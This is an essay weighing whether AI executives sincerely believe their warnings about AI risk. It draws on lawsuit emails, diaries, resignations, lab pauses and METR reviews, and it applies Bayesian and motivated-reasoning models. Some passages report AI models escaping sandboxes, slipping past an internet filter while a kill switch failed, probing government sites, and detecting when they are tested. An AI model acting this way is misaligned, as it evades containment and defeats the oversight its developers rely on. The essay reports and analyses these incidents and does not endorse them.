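In Landymore's *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched "Insane" Plan*, Hedley says OpenAI's executives did not dispute that AI was "potentially the most destructive technology ever invented", but discussed selling it anyway. If this account is right, it suggests that they weren't faking their fear. An executive can sincerely think a technology is dangerous and also expect governments to pay for it because of the danger.

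What people say in private is not necessarily candid. According to the same investigation, from 2017 Altman repeatedly told US intelligence officials that China had begun a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work, and that OpenAI would need billions of dollars in government money to keep up. When officials asked how he knew, he said, "I've heard things." One official who looked into the claim concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". That is one person's judgement, and the claim was about China, not about AI escaping control. But a speaker has as much reason to mislead a private audience with money to give as to mislead the public.

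### What OpenAI's founders wrote to one another

Musk was also a potential donor whom OpenAI's other founders wrote to in private. He helped found OpenAI in 2015 and gave it about $38 million. He left its board in 2018, later started xAI, and in 2024 sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, accusing them of abandoning the charitable mission. The lawsuit made years of the founders' correspondence public, and *OpenAI email archives* compiles much of it in order.

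The correspondence begins on 25 May 2015, when Altman told Musk he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. "I think the answer is almost definitely not," he wrote. He added that if AI was coming anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" at Y Combinator, the start-up investor he then ran. A nonprofit would hold the technology for the world, and the people working on it would be paid like start-up employees if it succeeded.

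Before OpenAI existed, Altman was arguing for building a dangerous technology because others would build it worse. He might also have written this to interest Musk, who was rich and already afraid of AI. In June Altman added that safety should be "a first-class requirement". In November he proposed bylaws that would require the board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. Such a rule would have limited his own freedom later, so the proposal is better evidence of concern than the line about safety.

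The emails also show Altman thinking about how safety statements would look. He and Musk had been planning a public letter on regulation. Altman advised waiting to release it until the new lab was under way, with a message to the effect that, "now that we are doing this", he had been thinking about what constraints the world needed. He expected more people to support the letter once it was out. Musk replied, "Agree on all."

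That December, Musk took care over the opening paragraph of OpenAI's launch announcement, which promised AI that would benefit humanity as a whole. "The whole point of this release is to attract top talent," he told Altman. OpenAI's most famous statement of its mission was therefore partly a recruitment advertisement, though it could still have been sincere. On launch day, Musk told the new staff in an internal message that they were badly outgunned but "have right on our side".

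Private and public statements differ more clearly on openness. In January 2016 an outsider warned Musk that giving AI away might make the world less safe. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, replied to the other founders that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. He wrote that sharing everything was still right for the time being "for recruitment purposes", and Musk answered "Yup."

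Two months later Brockman drafted an answer for a fact checker at Wired. He wrote that giving away research was the best approach in the short term, but that it might later be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately. The draft disclosed the plan to become less open, so it was not a lie, but it was less than candid because it left out the part about recruitment.

Musk's private fear was largely about who would control AI. In February 2016 he told Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that it would be very bad news if the company won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". This is good evidence of what Musk believed, because he had nothing to gain by describing his stress to a colleague who already agreed with him, and he was saying similar things to journalists. It is poor evidence of what Hassabis believed, since it is a competitor's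 opinion.

By 2017 the founders had the same fear about one another. Brockman and Sutskever told Musk that OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", and that creating a structure in which he could become the dictator was a bad idea. They were also unsure of Altman, and wrote to him that his stated reasons for wanting to be chief executive had changed, asking, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" They had worked closely with him for about two years and read his private messages, and they still couldn't tell what was driving him. Outsiders who are certain that Altman is sincere, or that he isn't, are claiming to know more than his co-founders did.

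### Brockman's diary

Brockman kept a diary, which is about as close as anyone gets to writing without an audience. In August 2017, while the founders were deciding whether OpenAI should become a for-profit company, he wrote, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" At the trial in 2026, he confirmed that his stake was worth nearly $30 billion and that he had put in no money to get it. According to Local News Matters, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked whether he had given back the other $29 billion, and Brockman conceded that he hadn't. He defended OpenAI by pointing to its nonprofit, whose stake he said was worth as much as $200 billion.

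The entry is embarrassing and shows that Brockman wanted to be very rich, but it isn't evidence that he thought the danger of AI was made up, since a person can want to be rich and also be afraid of AI. The diary entries that Molo pressed hardest were about money and honesty towards Musk, not about whether AI was safe.

Musk's lawyers also emphasized an entry from November 2017. Their court filing quoted Brockman as writing that he and his colleagues could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they turned it into a for-profit three months later "then it was a lie". The filing presented this as Brockman worrying about how to hide his plans. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) disputed that reading and printed more of the entry. According to OpenAI, Musk had demanded that Brockman and Sutskever commit to the nonprofit on his terms, and Brockman was explaining why they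 shouldn't promise something they might not do.

OpenAI's reading of that sentence is the more natural one, since somebody who refuses to make a promise because it might turn out false is trying not to lie. But the longer extract doesn't clear Brockman completely, because it includes his admission that "the true answer is that we want him out" and his prediction that Musk would "correctly" say they hadn't been honest with him in the end. The two sides still disagree about what Brockman had told Musk. Atkins (2026), in *'What Will Take Me To $1B?'*, reports that Brockman wrote the entry about a billion dollars just days after assuring Musk that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit. Yuan (2026), in *Personal diary of OpenAI's Brockman revealed to US jury in Musk lawsuit*, reports that Brockman testified he never made such a commitment.

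Musk's motives looked mixed too. He told the jury that safety was one reason for making OpenAI a nonprofit, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. Yet notes that OpenAI published from a September 2017 call show him looking for a way to turn it into some kind of corporation. He told the others that they "must tell the story and not lose moral high ground". On the same call, Sutskever suggested that the new company's mission could be to minimise existential risk by building friendly AGI, and Musk liked the idea of a company bound to its mission. In this private call the founders discussed both preventing extinction and keeping up appearances, and they seem to have been serious about both.

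These papers are the ones that lawyers for Musk and OpenAI wanted a jury to see. Musk's lawyers looked for evidence of greed and broken promises, and OpenAI's looked for evidence that Musk wanted control. Neither side had much reason to publish a routine memo in which the founders discussed a safety problem and agreed on what to do. If the released papers contain few careful discussions of risk, the founders may have had few, or the lawyers may have left them out because they helped neither side's case.

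The court never decided who was right about the mission. Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that in May 2026, after a three-week trial, a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The judge agreed and dismissed the case. Musk's lawyer promised an appeal, and Musk complained that he had lost on "a calendar technicality", in a post quoted in Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk*. The verdict neither vindicates Altman and Brockman nor supports Musk's accusations.

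The lawsuit also revealed the records of only some of the people who make safety claims. It disclosed files from OpenAI but not from Nvidia, so people can now check Altman's warnings against his private papers, but nobody has checked Huang's reassurances in the same way.

### People who left and people who stayed

Emails stop being useful evidence when leaders learn that a court may read them, but employees can still report what they see, and some have given up money to do so. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a clause that would have barred him from criticising the company. Alexander says the refusal could have cost him $2 million in shares. Kokotajlo then founded a nonprofit that warns about AI, and he puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80 per cent.

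Few people would risk that much money for the right to repeat something they thought was false. His case also shows why the silence of other former employees is weak evidence of what they think, since someone who signed such a clause may be content with the company, or may be worried and unable to say so.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 also cost him shares. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had been there for only four months and left two months before he would have received his first shares. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) said in its headline that he had spent three years at Anthropic, but he had spent most of that time at OpenAI. He still owns OpenAI shares, so he still has a financial interest in the industry. But he accused both companies of "gambling with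 our lives", and if his warning led governments to restrict AI, his OpenAI shares would probably lose value.

Coxon trained models, so he is a good witness to what researchers say to one another but a weaker one to what Amodei thinks. His accusation was also narrower than the headlines suggest. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he was afraid that it would, because people under pressure to race "have to cut corners". He also thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped colleagues to justify pressing on.

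The day after Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was right. (Alignment means getting AI systems to do what their makers intend.) He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

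Hubinger's statement is stronger evidence than another speech about powerful technology would be. He said that AI was dangerous and that his employer, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, didn't know how to make it safe. A company that wanted to profit from fear would claim that it alone knew how to do that. Courts give extra weight to admissions of this kind because people rarely invent facts that hurt them. Amodei published his own call for a slower pace three days later, so the chief executive and the head of alignment science were telling the public much the same thing, at least about the danger.

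Stanciuc concludes that the episode exposes a trap, not hypocrisy. Everyone involved seems to think the risk is real, and nobody thinks that stopping on their own would help. This explanation fits what Coxon and Hubinger wrote, but it is also the most flattering one for people who carry on. Coxon's remark about paranoia suggests that some of them may find it a little too convenient.

These witnesses are not independent. Amodei, Christiano, Kokotajlo and Coxon all worked at OpenAI, and Amodei and Christiano co-wrote an early paper on AI safety. People who share offices, friends and reading tend to share fears, and the companies may attract people who were already worried. Ten alarmed insiders are therefore weaker evidence that AI is dangerous than ten strangers who reached the same view separately. They are still good evidence that the alarm is sincere, because people can sincerely hold a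 belief they share with their colleagues.

Some of the alarm is about AI models that already exist. Coxon told Mills that models can now detect when someone is testing them, which he called "just a daily fact of working with these AIs", and that the recent hacking incidents had shown the danger. Fortune reported that after the summer's break-ins, OpenAI and Anthropic both said they were pausing some evaluations while they added monitoring and guardrails. It also reported that two current Anthropic employees had publicly agreed with Coxon.

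Two employees are a small sample, and worried employees have more reason to speak up than calm ones. But Coxon and Hubinger, like Exxon's scientists, are the people who see the results first. If Amodei and Altman were exaggerating the danger, their technical staff should be calmer than the two leaders, but the staff who spoke up sound at least as frightened. Either company would have a gap like ExxonMobil's if it assured the public that a model was safe while its own researchers believed it wasn't.

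## Do the companies act on their leaders' warnings?

A company can carry on as usual even when its employees are frightened, so its actions are a separate test of its leaders' warnings. Acting on a warning usually takes time or money, so it can be evidence that the leaders believe what they say.

### How much an act reveals

Suppose 100 leaders warn of catastrophe and 50 of them believe it. Each can do something costly, such as delaying a product. If 80 per cent of the sincere leaders and 40 per cent of the insincere ones would do it, 40 sincere and 20 insincere leaders act. Someone who sees a leader act can be 67 per cent confident that the leader is sincere, because 40 of the 60 are. If only 10 per cent of the insincere leaders would do it, 40 of the 45 who act are sincere, and the confidence rises to 89 per cent.

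This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. The odds after seeing the act equal the odds before it multiplied by the ratio of the two shares. Even odds become 2 to 1 in the first case (80 divided by 40) and 8 to 1 in the second (80 divided by 10).

So how much an action costs the company matters less than whether sincere leaders would be more willing than insincere ones to take it. A billion-dollar delay is no evidence of what a leader believes if a court ordered it, because sincere and insincere leaders would both obey. Inaction is also evidence. In the second case, 10 sincere and 45 insincere leaders do nothing, so a leader who does nothing has only an 18 per cent chance of being sincere.

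Nobody has measured these shares for AI executives, so any figure for a real act is a guess. Guessing is still useful because it requires asking what a leader who didn't believe the warning would have done in the same position.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the early stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling the delay "very substantial" for an industry whose leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He said no incident had prompted it. If so, the delay is stronger evidence that Anthropic acts on his warnings, since a company that has just had an accident may stop for the sake of appearances.

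The delay doesn't seem to have hurt Anthropic with investors. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares rose about 7 per cent when the market opened. Amodei could hardly have counted on that, since a late product more often worries shareholders. The timing is a better reason for suspicion, because Anthropic already had investors' money when it announced the delay. Its stock market listing 11 days earlier had raised $81 billion, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

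The delay also does little for safety. The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that Daniel Kokotajlo founded, put the delay into a model of AI progress and found that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks this is a slight underestimate. The figure is low because Anthropic's other research continues during the six weeks.

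Amodei and Lifland are measuring different things. Anthropic may sell its next model six weeks later than it could have, which is a real loss, while delaying the danger by less than a week. Such a delay can be good evidence that the company believes its warnings, even if it does almost nothing for safety. But the estimate of less than a week also suggests that Anthropic lost less ground to its rivals than six weeks implies.

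Anthropic may have given up even less. A commenter called Archimedes asked under StanislavKrym's post whether the company had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Outsiders can't rule this out. Another commenter, Jacob Young, replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick.

Staff transfers are harder to fake. Nolan reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. A leader who thought the danger was imaginary would be reluctant to take them off their previous work. But ordinary self-interest would explain some of the new work. The staff will help protect the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, and any company would want to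 stop thieves from copying its most valuable asset.

*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models. The pause gives up revenue, but a company can still use an unreleased model to build the next one. Amodei addressed this by separately promising that, for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research on making later models more capable.

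The wait would apply to every such model, though 14 days is less than six weeks. Lifland's group estimates that if Anthropic kept it up while AI took over AI research, the full automation of that research would be delayed by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. A 60-day wait would delay it by only about four months, because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

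The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks Amodei's September proposals would slow the AI race too little. He had compared the race to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and the proposals to slowing down to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) corrects the 50 to 85 and says the driver should stop. This is a strong objection to the plan as a safety measure, but a weaker one to Amodei's sincerity, because a leader who slows down only a little may fear both the dangers of AI and his competitors.

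Together, the delay, the transfers and the halted releases are perhaps twice as likely from a leader who believes the warning as from one who doesn't. If we start from even odds, this evidence raises the probability that the leader believes it to about 67 per cent.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI paused some of its training twice in the late summer of 2026, each time after something had gone wrong. On 18 August it said it had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (eWeek, 2026) adds that the model reached outside systems during cybersecurity tests, and that OpenAI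 admitted its safety rules were out of date and began to rewrite them.

The second pause covered OpenAI's most capable models and lasted until 1 October. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* links it to AI agents that had behaved unexpectedly towards government websites. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), which draws on OpenAI's incident report, gives a separate cause, a research model that found a gap on 20 September in the filter meant to keep it off the internet. TechSpot also reports that the kill switch failed. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI said that its frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds.

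These were sensible responses, but they are weak evidence of what Altman believes. Most companies would stop a machine that had broken out and might break out again, if only to avoid lawsuits. Suppose 90 per cent of sincere leaders and 70 per cent of insincere ones would have paused. If we had put the chance that Altman is sincere at 50 per cent, the pause would raise it to only about 56 per cent.

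OpenAI was also short of computing power. In September it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan to save capacity for existing ones, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. A company that needs chips for its customers loses less by pausing a training run. Siddiqui also reports that Altman had told staff OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. A pause not forced by an accident would be better evidence of Altman's beliefs than either of these two.

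### What Anthropic's founders gave up and what they kept

Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares. This is evidence that they want something besides money, but weaker evidence that they fear AI, because many rich people give away their fortunes, and a founder with $10 billion who gave away 80 per cent would still have $2 billion. A pledge also costs a founder nothing until the shares are handed over, whereas employees who gave up equity bore the loss immediately.

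Anthropic's founders are keeping control of the company. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (2026), their holding company has a single Anthropic share that carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on almost everything except the election of most of the board. The founders can give away their wealth without losing that vote. It lapses only if the number of founders in the holding company stays below three for 90 days.

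A founder who feared that shareholders would demand faster development would want this arrangement, and so would a founder who liked power. The arrangement is therefore very weak evidence for either motive. It does mean that Anthropic's founders can't easily blame the shareholders if the company races.

The one real limit on the founders' control of Anthropic is a trust that elects a majority of the board and whose trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock. People who wanted only power would be reluctant to give up the right to choose that majority. But the trust's powers can be amended, so how much the founders conceded depends on how hard it would be to amend them in a dispute.

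### Promises rewritten, missed and refused

The frontier companies have published policies on what they will do when a model becomes dangerous. Writing such a policy early lets a company decide before a finished product and a rival's launch make it harder to be cautious. If the company can rewrite the policy as soon as it becomes inconvenient, the policy commits it to very little.

OpenAI promised in July 2023 to use 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then for controlling AI far smarter than people. In May 2024 it broke up the team responsible. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Sutskever, resigned and said the team had struggled to get computing power. In April 2025 a new version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its main safety policy, allowed the company to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI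 said it would announce any such change and would stay more careful than that developer.

Anthropic made the bigger retreat. Its 2023 *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed it to stop training more powerful models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place first. The February 2026 version dropped the commitment to stop unilaterally. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping while competitors were racing ahead wouldn't help anyone.

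Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without the safety report that usually accompanies such a model, and published a short one about three weeks later. Google and other companies had promised governments this kind of openness. Google explained the delay by saying the first release was experimental, although the public could already use the model.

Musk's company, xAI, failed to keep an easier promise. In February 2025 it published a draft safety framework and promised a revised version within three months. xAI released the revision in August, after it had released a new flagship model, Grok 4. In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the law. The refusal broke no promise and was consistent with how Meta's leaders talk about risk.

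Anthropic's change matters most for safety, but xAI's delay may be better evidence of what a leader believes. A sincere leader could drop a promise to stop training because keeping it might let a worse company take the lead. xAI could have finished its document on time without falling behind competitors, and Musk has warned about AI for longer than almost any other executive. The missed deadline is consistent with Musk not meaning his warnings, or with him meaning them but not acting on them.

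Some commitments have since become legal duties. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a *Frontier Governance Framework* explaining how it meets California's and the EU's requirements. Complying with a law is good for safety but poor evidence of sincerity, since insincere companies have to comply too. Voluntary cooperation is better evidence. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but not xAI, took part in an outside assessment of whether AI agents could go rogue inside their own companies. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, describes the assessment in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

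### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR also checked one of Anthropic's own safety claims. Anthropic's current policy sets a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic meets this threshold when it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 described a significant speed-up from AI, but "not yet by a factor of 2".

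Anthropic sounded less certain in the version it kept private. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and that the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote in the private version that it was plausible the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

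In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early warning threshold. METR had made a related criticism of the previous report, from February, in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), objecting that Anthropic's argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating all of it.

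The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny, but it matters because the threshold is 2. The public sentence was true according to Anthropic's central estimate, but it wasn't candid, because it left out the company's doubt about which side of the threshold it was on. The omission also made the situation sound less alarming, which is the opposite of what someone using fear to sell AI would want.

Anthropic had also recently changed its threshold for automated research, which its *Risk Report* (2026) lists among the changes since the February report. Rewriting a test just before applying it looks bad, although an early definition of something nobody has seen before may need fixing. In its November stock market filing, Anthropic first said that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR's review, it said that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected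 from future models.

Most of METR's team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though Brinsa reports that neither 1.3 times nor three times would have surprised them. Readers can't check the reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, acknowledged that the removals made METR's work harder to check.

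That reason is convenient but may also be correct. If Anthropic believes faster AI research is dangerous, it has good grounds for not publishing instructions. The same reason doesn't apply to the wording of the August sentence, because "roughly two" would not have taught a competitor anything useful.

METR could make these criticisms only because Anthropic gave it access to unreleased models' test scores, internal training metrics and researchers. That access began on 12 August, a month before Amodei promised to embed outside evaluators. METR kept control of its conclusions and could tell readers when a redaction mattered. Anthropic also volunteered in its report that one of its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse had had a gap for eleven months before anyone noticed, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the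 blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, often a critic of the company, thought better of it for admitting alarming things it could have kept quiet, provided it isn't silently leaving out the worst.

Inviting a critic in is better evidence of sincerity than the six-week delay. If 60 per cent of sincere leaders and 20 per cent of insincere ones would do it, the invitation raises the probability that a leader is sincere from 50 to 75 per cent. The figure for insincere leaders would be lower than 20 per cent if Anthropic had not kept the right to redact.

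### "If we stop, someone worse takes the lead"

The companies' main defence for doing less than their warnings seem to demand is that others would keep developing AI if one company stopped. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls halting development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* say every company and country faces the same pressure not to stop alone.

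The invented executive who builds to reduce the danger reasons in the same way. RogerDearnaley, another commenter under StanislavKrym's post, makes the argument with larger numbers, putting the chance of things going well at 80 per cent if Anthropic builds quickly and 60 per cent if anyone else does. The argument then depends on whether the others would carry on if Anthropic stopped.

This defence explains a pattern in Amodei's proposals. In September, he committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators at once but said that limiting the pace of progress needed cooperation between companies, some of it legally difficult without government help. In November, he offered to wait 14 days alone and proposed that everybody wait 60 to 90 days. A sincere leader who believed the defence would behave like this, but so might one who only wanted to sound worried without falling behind competitors.

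The two differ in how they treat steps that the defence doesn't cover. One such step is taking precautions that cost money but don't give up the lead. Another is telling the public how fast research is going. A third is supporting a law that would bind one's own company along with its rivals, because nobody gains the lead if everyone has to slow down. Amodei does ask for such a law. The defence therefore excuses Anthropic for not stopping alone, but not for the wording of the August report.

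It also doesn't explain why a company has to be in front. Amodei's strategy is a "race to the top", in which Anthropic's safety practices attract staff and customers, which pushes other companies to copy those practices. He admits in a footnote that this works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. Mowshowitz (2026) takes up this admission in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and argues that Anthropic's race to the top also draws everyone else into a race to superintelligence. Staying near the front may still be worthwhile if a company loses influence quickly as it falls behind, but that is a reason to keep up with the leaders rather than overtake them.

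The bigger problem is that the argument depends only on the difference between two chances of avoiding disaster, so it would excuse any risk as long as a rival's was worse. If RogerDearnaley's numbers were 10 per cent for Anthropic and 5 per cent for a rival, the same reasoning would still favour Anthropic building, even though the result would be a disaster nine times out of ten.

Each company thinks some other developer is the reckless one, but they can't all be the safest. Altman wanted to build AI before Google did, Musk was afraid of Hassabis, and some of OpenAI's staff left to found Anthropic. The companies' written policies now also depend on what their rivals do. OpenAI may loosen its rules if a rival does, and Anthropic no longer promises to stop while its competitors continue. If each company waits for the others to be careful, one reckless developer can lower the standard for all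 of them.

A leader can keep the defence from excusing everything by saying in advance what would make him stop regardless of his rivals. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That limit depends on his own belief, and he names no test result or incident that would change it. The delay is a firmer test because it has a date. Nolan reports that Anthropic may extend it if the company isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. If the work isn't finished by then and OpenAI is about to release something better, Anthropic will have to choose between extending the delay and keeping up with OpenAI.

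## Can incentives change what an executive sincerely believes?

If Anthropic's leaders decide in January that they can safely resume pretraining, they could mean it and still be saying it because of the money. In that case, motivated reasoning would have changed their beliefs before they spoke.

### The price of a convenient belief

A simple model treats this as a trade-off between what a belief is worth to the person who holds it and what it costs her to be wrong. Suppose the evidence, fairly weighed, puts the risk of a disaster at π. An executive gains b for each unit by which her own estimate, x, falls below π, because a lower estimate lets her sleep better or sell more convincingly. But a false estimate leads her into bad decisions, which cost her c times the square of the error. Her net gain is

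b(π − x) − c(π − x)²

This is largest when a little more comfort would cost exactly what it is worth, which happens at

x = π − b/(2c)

If π is 0.20, b is 0.1 and c is 0.5, she believes the risk is 0.10. She would be sincere in stating that figure, even though it understates the danger by half. Nobody does this calculation consciously. The formula only describes the belief that results when comfort favours a lower estimate and the harm from mistakes favours an accurate one.

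Only costs she bears herself count towards c. If half of them fall on other people, c drops to 0.25 and her estimate drops to zero. Delay also lowers her estimate. If she bears the whole cost but not for ten years, and discounts the future at 5 per cent a year, c is worth about 0.31 to her today and she believes the risk is about 4 per cent. An AI executive who underrates the danger benefits this year, while the disaster might be a decade away and would mostly hurt people outside her company.

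If the executive thinks her rivals would build the same machine anyway, the risk of extinction gives her little reason to avoid self-deception, even though extinction would kill her too. c is the harm she suffers from her own mistake, and on that view her mistake changes very little. The companies' main defence for carrying on therefore also makes self-deception easier.

In this model, a biased person still responds to evidence. If new evidence raises π from 0.20 to 0.30, the executive's belief rises from 0.10 to 0.20, as much as an unbiased person's would. A leader who became more worried after the Hugging Face break-in was paying attention, but he could still be too calm, or too alarmed if his interests bias him in that direction.

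### People who learn which side they are on

This kind of bias is hard to test for outside a laboratory, because people usually choose their side and may do so because they already believe in it. Experimenters avoid this problem by assigning sides at random.

The economists Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) review a series of such experiments in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, several of which used a fictitious lawsuit. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021) collect the figures in *Self-Persuasion*. In one version with 160 people, those who argued for the plaintiff put a fair settlement $17,710 higher than those who argued for the defendant, and expected the judge to award $14,527 more.

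In another version, with 94 people, some participants learned their side before they read the case papers and others only afterwards. Opponents disagreed by about $26,000 more over a fair settlement when they had known their side while reading. A later replication found effects about half as large. Babcock and Loewenstein conclude that the bias comes from evaluating information selectively, and that it causes negotiations to fail because each side sees the other's honest offer as an insult.

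In 2019, Schwardmann and van der Weele tested whether people deceive themselves before trying to persuade others. Participants took an intelligence test, and half then learned that they could earn €15 by convincing strangers, face to face, that they had done well. Before meeting anyone, each participant privately estimated their chance of having finished in the top two of a group of four, and was rewarded for accuracy. Across two rounds with 688 people in total, those who expected to persuade someone were about 6 percentage points more confident than the rest. The first round's result depended on a single, unusually modest participant, but the effect appeared again in the second round, which had 400 people.

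The experimenters also gave people partly random feedback on the test, so some became more confident by chance. Those people were more persuasive, both in what they said and in how they came across, according to the researchers' post *persuasion and self persuasion* (2020). A chief executive who talks to investors every week therefore does better if she believes her own pitch, which makes b larger for her than for an employee who works only in the laboratory.

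The best evidence from outside the laboratory comes from debating competitions, where the organisers assign sides at random and give each team 15 minutes to prepare. Schwardmann and colleagues surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four such competitions, and paid them for accurate answers. For a debate on free movement in the European Union, they asked how likely it was that more than 35 per cent of British people in a poll saw more disadvantages than advantages in the Schengen area. Just before speaking, debaters rated the facts that helped their side as about 7 percentage points more likely to be true than their opponents did. They also gave their side a better chance of winning in the other rooms than their opponents gave it, even though their own skill made no difference there.

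After an hour of argument, the gap on facts had barely narrowed and was still about 5 points, although debaters could name more arguments for the other side. Experienced debaters had about half the usual bias on facts, but they were just as overconfident in their side's case. The researchers trace part of the effect to preparation, when debaters collected more arguments for their own side and then didn't allow for having gone looking for them.

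These effects are only about a fifth as large as the average in comparable laboratory studies, and one result doesn't fit the simple model. At two of the competitions, the researchers varied the prize for accuracy between €5 and €50. Multiplying c by ten should have cut the bias to a tenth, but the bias on facts didn't shrink. Perhaps the stakes were still too small, since even with the larger prize, bias cost a debater only about €2 in expected winnings. Or perhaps people can't reduce the bias when they have a reason to be accurate, because they don't notice it. In that case, having more to lose from an AI disaster might not make an executive any less biased.

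### The bankers who bought second homes

Mortgage bankers before the financial crisis had far more at stake than €2. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) tested the common assumption that they had sold mortgage investments knowing house prices would collapse. It looked at what the bankers did with their own houses. They might have talked up the market to earn a bonus, but they had no professional reason to overpay for a holiday home, so their personal purchases are evidence of what they believed.

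The study compared 400 mid-level managers in securitisation, the business of bundling mortgages into investments, with 400 stock analysts who didn't cover homebuilders and 400 lawyers who didn't practise property law. Most of the managers came from the register of a 2006 industry conference. The study used public records to track everyone's home purchases and sales from 2000 to 2010. If the managers had foreseen the crash, they should have sold early or at least avoided buying more.

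They did neither. In 2005, near the top of the market, 12.1 purchases per 100 homeowners among the managers were of a second home or a move to a more expensive one, compared with 7.0 among the analysts and 8.2 among the lawyers. After adjusting for age and existing second homes, the difference from the analysts is statistically significant, but the difference from the lawyers isn't. The managers' homes also did worse over the decade than those of either comparison group, and managers at the firms that fared worst in the crisis did particularly badly.

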